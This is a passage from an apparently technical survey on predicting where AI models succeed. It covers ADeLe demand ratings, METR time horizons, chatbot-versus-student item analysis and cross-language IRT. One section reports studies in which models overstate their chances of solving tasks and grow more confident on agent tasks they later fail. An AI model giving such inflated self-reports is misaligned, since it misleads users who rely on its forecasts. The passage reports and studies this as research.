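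Readability also trades off against accuracy. The random forest has readable inputs, but nobody can follow how its many trees reach a probability. Zhou and colleagues tried predicting success from the readable profile with averaging formulas. The best formula had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.84 and 0.01 for the random forest on familiar tasks. The formula's percentages were off by about 11 points on average, even though the abilities apparently came from the same questions it had to predict. Logistic regression, which adds up the ratings with a fixed weight for each, is a reasonable compromise. Its AUROC was 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, but only 0.61 for o1 on those benchmarks.

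### A language model as the rater

Relying on GPT-4o to rate the questions is a worry, especially since it is also one of the 15 models under test. If it rates a hard question as easy and then gets it wrong, ADeLe will not predict the failure. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the human panel correlated with its wrong answers. The correlation averaged −0.06 across the 18 demands, so there was no general link. For single demands it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, but with only about 50 ratings per demand these figures are very uncertain.

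Replacing the rater made little difference. The AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater and 0.71 with a small Llama model. GPT-4o's ratings also barely changed when the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions.

When GPT-4o and the panel disagreed by two levels or more, GPT-4o always gave the higher rating. One such question asked what results from fertilisation. The panel rated its demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4, then answered the question correctly. A map with such errors would make people too cautious, which is less dangerous than overconfidence.

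A more serious limit is that the panel and GPT-4o both rate a question by how hard it should be. Language models sometimes fail questions that look easy to everyone, and no rubric of this kind would give those questions a high rating. Two wordings of the same question would also usually get the same ratings, even if the model answers only one correctly.

### Strong models and agents

The questions were also too easy for the best models. Even at level 5, the strongest of the 15 models had a success rate well above 0%, so the data contain few clear failures for a predictor to learn from. This may partly explain why the AUROCs for reasoning models fell so far.

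It also makes their profiles less trustworthy. Some abilities come out above 5, the highest level in the data. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20 with a success rate of zero, and weight it as heavily as all the real data together. This hardly matters for a weak model whose success rate is already near zero at level 5. For a strong model that still gets most level-5 questions right, the position of the boundary depends largely on this assumption.

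Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would re-rate the hardest questions from 5 to "10 and above". This should leave old ratings intact while extending the scale for better models. Someone would then have to find enough questions at those levels and rate them reliably, which may be difficult for both people and models.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before and are now obsolete. Microsoft says GPT-5 does better on reasoning tasks, but gives no figures for how well ADeLe predicts its success. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it built the first version, and asks other researchers to help build new versions. There seem to be no published predictions for agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a web browser. The first version covers only text. Its ratings are set before anyone has tried the question, but an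 agent's task can become harder partway through, for example when a web page fails to load or a file is missing.

Updating the map for a new model is straightforward. Someone has to run the model on the 16,108 questions, or on a reduced set of 6,179 that gave nearly the same profiles, and train a new predictor, but the questions' demand ratings can stay the same.

### Asking the model itself

A user could instead ask the model whether it can do the task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how good such forecasts are. They asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks in a single attempt, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off extended reasoning because a model that can reason at length may solve the task before giving its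 forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the instructions warned that a failure would have serious consequences. Most models did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models seemed to improve from one version to the next.

A model's overconfidence is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish tasks it will solve from tasks it will fail. If its forecasts average 90% and it succeeds 60% of the time, a user who has kept records can lower the forecasts. But if it gives both kinds of task the same forecast, no adjustment can separate them.

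In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned a dollar, a wrong one cost a dollar, and the model could decline. Each model had an even chance of being able to solve each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while predicting success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, but all of them remained overconfident. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more as they went on, mainly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by getting much better at choosing between them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

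These models became more cautious in general, which reduced their over-reliance on themselves, to borrow a term used for people. Their choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so better forecasts should lead to better choices.

Nobody seems to have compared these forecasts with ADeLe on the same tasks and models. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 100 tasks in which outside predictors did better than the models' own confidence. However, asking the model for a forecast requires no question bank and works for agents. Giving the model's forecast to the predictor as a 20th number could combine the two methods.

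Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on real software repairs, with up to 70 steps per task, and asked for a new forecast after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. The Sonnet models' forecasts separated success from failure best in the early steps. After that, the models slowly grew more confident on tasks they later failed, so a user who asks such an agent how a job is going may get a less useful answer late in the job than near the start.

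## METR's time horizon: a boundary that moves every few months

The difficulty of a long task is hard to judge from its wording, but we can time a skilled person doing it. METR uses that time as its measure of difficulty. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person. This boundary is easier to understand than an IRT ability of 1.2 or a profile of 18 demands, because most people have some idea what a two-hour job is.

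### Human time in place of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

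They then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, a task twice as long as the horizon has a 35% chance of success, and a task half as long as the horizon has a 65% chance.

This is the two-parameter IRT model with $\log_2 h$ as the ability and $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty. METR sets the difficulties beforehand from how long people take to do the tasks, so an agent's horizon, like an ADeLe profile, doesn't depend on which other agents took the test. METR also fits one slope per agent instead of one per task, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate because there are far more tasks than agents.

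The method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their IRT model lets a task be easier or harder for AI than its length suggests. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

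One reason may be that the recorded times include more than the work itself. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Whatever the cause, giving an agent a 5-minute job instead of a 20-minute one may reduce the risk of failure very little.

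### The price of more reliability

Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$h_p = h \times 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. Horizons at 80% were roughly a fifth as long, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.6. GPT-5 had a similar ratio later that year, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

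METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon at 99%. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending the curve beyond the data is no substitute, because the answer depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility of a different shape, in which the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This table compares the two for a model with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes:

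| Success rate required | Horizon on METR's curve, with a β of 0.6 | Horizon on a half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |

By 99% the two curves differ almost threefold.

A model with a 50% success rate overall can also have a much higher or lower chance of success on a particular task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed third. If a new job closely resembles an old one, a user would learn more from a record of which jobs the agent has done before than from the time horizon.

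### How quickly a map goes out of date

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They also report that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

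At that rate, the boundary moves by a factor of $2^{m/3.6}$ in $m$ months. Suppose somebody publishes a map of the best available model, and users go on consulting it after switching to newer models. If the slope stays at 0.6, the map goes wrong as follows:

| Age of the map | Growth of the horizon | True success rate where the map gives 50% | True success rate where the map gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
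| 3 months | 1.8 times | 62% | 87% |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 73% | 92% |
| 12 months | 10 times | 88% | 97% |

If the map showed a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a user who wanted 80% reliability would only give the model tasks of up to two hours. Six months later, that limit would be over six hours. Until somebody updated the map, she would do work herself that the model would usually get right, and after a year this would waste a lot of her time.

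She can't correct the map by multiplying everything by 3.2. The trend describes the best models, and she may still be using an old one, for which the old map remains correct. Progress also comes in jumps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate went from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

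The starting figure may also be off by more than six months of progress. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to show where the model began to fail. In January, METR (2026) had moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the newer, harder tasks are partly a response.

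Human completion times are another source of error. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated how uncertainty about human times affects the horizons. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. METR's data are therefore better evidence that maps go out of date quickly than of where any one model's boundary lies.

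Keeping a map current is possible but slow. METR runs a new model six times on each task and then checks for cheating and technical faults, which takes at least one or two weeks. It doesn't test every release. The human times, like ADeLe's ratings, can stay the same until the tasks become too easy for models. Then somebody has to find longer tasks and, ideally, pay skilled people to spend days on them.

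### Whether a software boundary holds for other work

A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't carry over to other domains, except as a very rough guide to the pace of improvement. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

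According to Epoch AI, when software time horizons were around an hour, the best AI systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on an ordinary computer desktop. People succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. A user who had read about the one-hour horizon would have expected AI to almost always succeed at a two-minute job. The horizon can also underestimate models, which could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

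Growth rates may also differ across subjects. According to Epoch AI, the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models on the results. Other subjects may not have sped up as much. Multiplying every row of an old map by 3.2 could therefore correct users' under-reliance on models for software but lead them to rely too much on models for legal advice.

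A model's horizon can differ even between two sets of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real open-source programs. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on the repairs, whereas o1 had 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 on the repairs. The time estimates for the repairs explain part of the difference. Annotators had judged that some repairs would take an engineer who knew the program less than 15 minutes, but METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to do four of them.

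So it matters whose working time the map is based on. On a handful of jobs from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI success rates were more consistent with the contractors' times. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes, yet the models failed in all 30 or so attempts. The sample is tiny, but if the same ratio held for today's models, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to a job that an insider could finish in 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Someone who compares the horizon with her own working time on material she knows well will overestimate the agent. This mistake is easy to make because most people know how long a job takes them, but not how long it would take a stranger.

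*BRIDGE* (2026) looks for a way to predict human completion times from models' results, which would make maps much easier to extend because new domains would not need their own timing studies. But it may work poorly for short jobs. If AI difficulty is nearly flat across jobs that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found, models' results contain little information about whether a job takes a person 5 minutes or 25.

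### Messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program scores the result. To see how much this inflates the models' results, Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or a mistake that can't be undone. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The average task had about three of the 16 and none had more than eight, so the curve has no data for work as messy as writing a good research paper, which they estimate would have between 9 and 15.

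The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time. They also found no sign that models improved more slowly on messy tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner halves.

Kinniment and colleagues find that models are still improving on hard-to-score tasks but remain poor at some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

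Tests on real office work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he estimated for matching models from Epoch AI's index. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare very different tasks, and both METR-style figures are indirect estimates. If the companies count the time their own staff would spend, the difference in speed between insiders and outsiders could account for a good part of the gap. But a user with a messy job is in much the same position as those staff, so her boundary is probably closer to the companies' figures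 than to the METR-style ones.

### Updates that make a model worse

As long as models only improve, an out-of-date map mostly causes people to miss uses that have become safe. If an update makes a model worse at something, the old map will mark unsafe questions as safe. Average scores can hide this. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% on software and lowers it from 90% to 70% on tax. The average stays at 75%, but someone who relies on the old map and uses the model only for tax now gets three times as many wrong answers.

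Kwa and colleagues' results contain two possible cases of a newer model doing worse than an older one, though neither is strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average success rate of 4% on seven eight-hour research problems, compared with 11% for its predecessor, although it did better on the 97 tasks in METR's main collection (58% against 46%). On the main collection, GPT-4 Turbo scored 23%, while an earlier version of GPT-4 had scored 30%. The researchers give no error margins for these averages, and with so few tasks, both declines could be due to chance.

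A mapmaker could look for losses by keeping 30 questions from each task family that the old map marks as 90% safe and testing every new version on them. She might raise an alarm when the model gets seven or more wrong. That will happen less than 3% of the time if its true success rate is still 90%, and 84% of the time if the rate has fallen to 70%. With 30 task families, she would ask 900 questions per update and get roughly one false alarm, so she should use fresh questions to retest any family that sets off the alarm. A fall from 90% to 85% would set it off only about 15% of the time, so users would usually get 50% more errors without warning.

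## Chatbots and students on the same exam questions

METR judges how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and exam boards judge how hard a question is by how many people get it wrong. Such measures already exist for thousands of questions, but they help map where models are reliable only if models struggle with the same questions as people, and on one recent test they didn't. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots a chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. The chatbots averaged 81% on the nine questions that more than 80% of students got right, and 85% on the four that most students got wrong.

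Across all 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' success rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07). With so few questions, the true correlation could be as high as 0.36, but even then student results would be a poor guide to which questions chatbots answer correctly.

### Six chatbots and two exams

The researchers, from Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science, also used the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which over 4,800 people had taken. Both tests are multiple-choice and include diagrams. The researchers tested an older and a newer version of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Gemini (1.5 Pro and 3 Pro) and Claude Sonnet (3.5 and 4.5). They gave each version each test as a PDF in 20 separate sessions and asked for a list of final answers, which produced 120 answer sheets per test. They then reduced the data to about ten people for every chatbot sheet, and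 the chemistry percentages appear to come from 96 sheets.

The table shows the ten chemistry questions that the stricter of their two methods picked out.

| Question | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 86% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |
| 5 | 92% | 80% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 14 | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | 78% | 36% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

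### From a gap to differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between two groups' success rates on an item when the test-takers compared have equal ability. A gap in overall success rates on the item isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may simply be better at the subject. Here people are the reference group, which serves as the baseline, and chatbots are the focal group, which is the group under study. To compare test-takers of similar ability, researchers match them on their rest score, the number of other items they got right. For question 16, that is the score on the remaining 21 questions, so the answer to question 16 doesn't affect the match.

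These invented results show why matching matters:

| Rest score | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 of 500 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| High | 450 of 500 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| All | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

The chatbots lead the students by 20 points overall, but only because more of the chatbots have high ability. Chatbots and students of the same ability do equally well, so there is no differential item functioning (DIF).

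The Mantel–Haenszel method makes this comparison with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In each band $k$ of rest scores, let $A_k$ students be right and $B_k$ wrong, and let $C_k$ chatbots be right and $D_k$ wrong, with $N_k$ test-takers in total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}$$

A value of 1 means no difference, below 1 means the item favours the chatbots, and above 1 means it favours the students. In the invented example $\alpha$ is 1, whereas the bottom row alone would give 0.33. Zeinfeld and colleagues used up to four bands and flagged an item if the result was statistically significant and one group's odds were at least 1.5 times the other's.

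Without matching, the ratio is 0.07 for question 16 and 6.1 for question 22. Students averaged 71% on the whole test and chatbots 76%, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain gaps that large. It could easily explain a small gap, such as 70% versus 78% on question 4, which neither method flagged.

The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss a difference that changes direction. If an item favours chatbots among low scorers and students among high scorers, the two effects may cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this:

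$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0+\beta_1R+\beta_2G+\beta_3RG$$

$P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $R$ is the rest score, and $G$ is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the chatbots have the same advantage or disadvantage, $\beta_2$, at every score. With a $\beta_2$ of 1.1, their odds of a correct answer are three times as high, so a chatbot has a 75% chance where a student with the same rest score has 50%. The interaction term $\beta_3$ lets the gap vary with ability. If $\beta_2$ is 2 and $\beta_3$ is −0.2, the chatbots' advantage shrinks as scores rise, disappears at a rest score of 10 and becomes a disadvantage above that.

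The researchers fitted the formula with neither group term, then with $\beta_2$, then with both. They flagged an item if either addition was statistically significant and the two together improved a standard measure of fit by at least 0.035.

### Labels that point in opposite directions

The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Regression flagged ten on each test. Mantel–Haenszel also flagged all 20 of these, but in the opposite direction. Question 16, for example, is listed as a chatbot advantage under one method and a chatbot disadvantage under the other.

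The chemistry success rates agree with all ten regression labels but contradict the Mantel–Haenszel list, which has chatbots at an advantage on exactly the eight questions where they scored lower than students and at a disadvantage on nine where they scored higher. Matching can reverse an occasional gap, but hardly all 17, so the paper's two columns are almost certainly swapped. Zeinfeld and colleagues instead interpreted the conflict as a disagreement between the methods. Swapping the columns would also reconcile the entrance exam lists, though the published success rates don't cover that exam.

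Question 20 is on neither list, although every chatbot got it right and only 55% of students did. This may be because a group with no wrong answers has infinite odds of success, which can make both calculations unreliable.

### The placebo test

To see how often the methods flag items by mistake, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and reran the analysis 50 times for each test. Any item flagged in these runs is a false positive, since both groups are human.

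On the entrance exam, regression raised no false alarms. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged many different items once or twice, and a few in 8% to 10% of runs, so the researchers concluded that it is too noisy to use alone. That seems harsh, because by their counts it flagged about 3% of items in the placebo runs on that exam, and up to 5% would be expected with a 5% significance threshold. When the focal group was chatbots, it flagged 73%.

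On the chemistry test, regression raised more false alarms than Mantel–Haenszel did. Most came from questions 5, 9 and 10. Regression flagged each of these in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. Success on these three questions barely correlated with students' rest scores (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers therefore recommend using regression only on questions with a correlation of at least 0.20, which rules out question 5.

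### 120 answer sheets from six models

The placebo test has a more serious flaw. It used 60 different people in place of the chatbots, but the chatbot answer sheets came from six models answering the same questions repeatedly, and a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent test-takers that such data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

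Here $n$ is 120 sheets, $m$ is 20 runs per model, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same model on the same question. The 120 sheets are equivalent to 25 independent test-takers if $\rho$ is 0.2, about 11 if it is 0.5, and 6 if every run of a model gives the same answers.

A fairer placebo would pick six students at random and copy each one's answers 20 times. On a question that 70% of students get right, all six would be right in about 12% of samples, and at most three would be right in about 26%. With 120 answer sheets, either result could look like strong evidence of DIF. The gaps on questions such as 16 and 22 may well be real for these six models, but they are much weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

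Chatbots also differ from one another. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024), an earlier study of the three older models, measured how often a test-taker gets a harder question right and an easier one wrong. All three chatbots did this much more often than people did, but ChatGPT's pattern stood out from the other two on the chemistry test, and Gemini's did on the entrance exam. A warning about the average chatbot may therefore be wrong for the one a person uses.

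Most of the differences between chatbots and people were no longer statistically significant when chatbots made up a quarter of the data instead of 5%. This is partly because the chatbots' answers then helped determine which questions counted as hard. Strugatski and Alexandron also had only 60 people in that comparison, down from 380, which made any difference harder to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to calibrate a question bank on a mixture of people and models.

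Pooling two generations of chatbots is also a problem because the newer ones scored much higher. The 48% on question 6 could mean that every model was right about half the time, or that the newer three were nearly always right and the older three nearly always wrong. If half the sheets came from newer models, those models were right at most 48% of the time on question 22 and 73% on question 15, even assuming the older ones were always wrong. Both figures are below the students' success rates. On questions 5, 6, 7 and 14, however, the newer models could have beaten the students, so they may no longer be weak there. The chatbots' advantages are more certain. On question 19, the older models must have been right at least 60% of the time, even if the newer ones always were, against 37% of students.

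The way the researchers asked for answers may also have added errors. An older chatbot that has to reply with only a list of answers can't write out its calculations, and misreading one page can make several answers wrong. The researchers also counted skipped questions as wrong. Someone who asks about one question at a time might see fewer mistakes.

### Why some questions were hard for chatbots

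Two chemistry experts examined the questions that regression had flagged. They thought the chatbots did well where a firm rule gives the answer, as in assigning oxidation states in question 19. The chatbots also avoided some common student mistakes. In question 12, they treated table salt as made of ions, whereas many students think it is made of atoms.

The experts attributed the failures to diagrams, wording and long calculations. Questions 6 and 7 require students to interpret incomplete pictures of solutions, such as ones that leave out the water molecules. In question 15, students have to infer from the phrase "were measured under the same conditions" that the gas volumes are proportional to the amounts of gas. Question 14 requires several steps to get from a gas volume to a mass, so an early mistake makes the final answer wrong.

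These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The experts knew beforehand which group each question favoured, and they didn't check unflagged questions for the same features. They also said that having several steps favoured the chatbots on question 16 but worked against them on question 14. They offered no explanation for question 22, where the chatbots did worst. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of 42,180 school test questions, notes that reviews of flagged items are often confusing or inconclusive. A better check would be to write each question in two versions, one with a diagram and one with the same information in words, and see whether the chatbots' success changes.

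### Difficulty for models and for people on larger exams

Larger studies also find that models and people struggle with different questions, though mostly in a less dangerous way. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four exams and compared the resulting question difficulties with those based on real test-takers.

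| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation of the two difficulties | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

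The low correlation in medicine is partly a ceiling effect. At least 90% of the models solved 76% of the medical questions, so the questions varied little in difficulty for the models.

For a user, the last column matters most. It was rare for most of the models to fail a question that people found easy, so someone who avoided giving a model hard exam questions would mainly miss out on correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. But the column gives only limited reassurance, because it doesn't count a question that 40% of models fail. The researchers also removed SAT questions that depend on figures, and some of the worst chatbot failures in the chemistry study involved diagrams.

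*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used far more models, between 4,354 and 5,870 for each of six benchmarks. It compared how hard the questions were for the models with indicators of how hard they are for people, such as school grade, number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. These indicators are rough substitutes for human results, since a school grade shows when pupils learn a topic, not how many get a question wrong.

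Zhou and colleagues found their trend over a much wider range of difficulty, so these weak correlations don't contradict it. But among questions from one exam, difficulty for humans is a poor predictor of difficulty for chatbots. This is a concern for any map based on difficulties estimated from human candidates, such as those by Zheng and colleagues for medicine and by Taschetto and Fileto for Brazil's entrance exam.

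Difficulties based on other models seem to be a better guide. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty for models, then tested Qwen3 models that hadn't been used to estimate those difficulties. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

Asking a model to rate the questions is not a good substitute. When Li and colleagues did this, the ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for people. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The ratings also barely helped predict the models' own errors (average AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing). Li and colleagues call this a lack of self-knowledge, but they asked the models how hard the questions were for students and showed them the correct answers. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4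 tended to underestimate difficulty and was particularly poor at recognising hard questions on a reading and writing test.

### Models as simulated students

Trying out new exam questions on students is expensive. Language models could give exam boards a cheap replacement if they made mistakes like students', but on their own they usually don't. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models on reading, history and economics questions. They checked whether the models gave the right answer a higher probability on questions that more students got right. The correlations were strongest for one level of English reading, at 0.32 to 0.56. In some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, a few models were more confident on the ones that pupils found harder. These results are a best case, because the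 researchers had adjusted the models' confidence to fit the students' answers.

The results for college algebra look more promising. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) found that difficulties based on GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those based on students' answers. But a correlation only shows that the questions are in roughly the right order. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the questions ran from −2 to 2. An error that large could put an easy question among the hard ones on a map.

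Zhou, Liu and their colleagues got much better estimates of question difficulty by telling models exactly what each imaginary student could and couldn't do. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had answered, and described each student by five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. For the most successful model, the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86. When the mix of skills also matched the real pupils, the correlation reached 0.90 and the typical error fell from 6.31 to 0.90. Vaguer instructions are much less effective. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

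This shows that a model can imitate a pupil's mistakes when given a list of them. That could be useful to exam boards, but it doesn't help chatbot users, who need to know which mistakes the model makes when it is asked for the correct answer.

### Which exceptions to tell people about

A user who chooses questions for a chatbot by how hard they would be for a person will miss many good answers and accept some bad ones. DIF tests can help mapmakers find the questions where these mistakes are most likely. The tests also work for other pairs of groups, including models answering in different languages.

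DIF analysis compares each question with the rest of the test, so it can't detect a weakness that affects every question equally. It can also flag a question that a model usually gets right, so a flag doesn't by itself mean that a model's answer is unsafe to trust. The chatbots did worse than comparable students on question 7 but were still right 67% of the time. They were right 69% of the time on question 18, which regression did not flag, so trusting their answer carries about the same risk on both questions.

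Mapmakers should therefore use DIF to decide what to investigate, then measure how often the user's own model succeeds. Suppose the flagged items suggest that diagrams are a problem. They could give the model 100 fresh questions with diagrams and 100 without, matched so that students find both sets equally hard. If the model gets 60 of the diagram questions right and 85 of the others, the gap is about four times its standard error. The map should list diagram questions separately and note that the model gets only about 60% of them right and that even ones that look easy need checking.

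## The same questions across languages and model families

The difficulties on a competence map come from particular models' answers, usually in English. Anyone who uses the map in Swahili, or with another developer's model, assumes that the same questions will be easy or hard. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, tests this assumption on two translated benchmarks. They ran 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in 7 languages. They then fitted IRT to each language separately.

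### Whether languages agree on what is hard

To compare more than two languages at once, Dhar and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. Each language ranks the questions from easiest to hardest, and W measures how well the rankings agree:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of languages and $n$ the number of questions. Each question has a total, which is the sum of its ranks across the languages, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If three questions rank 1, 2, 3 in both English and French, and 1, 3, 2 in Swahili, the totals are 3, 7 and 8. Their average is 6, so $S$ is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and $W$ is 0.78. If the rankings were identical, $W$ would be 1.

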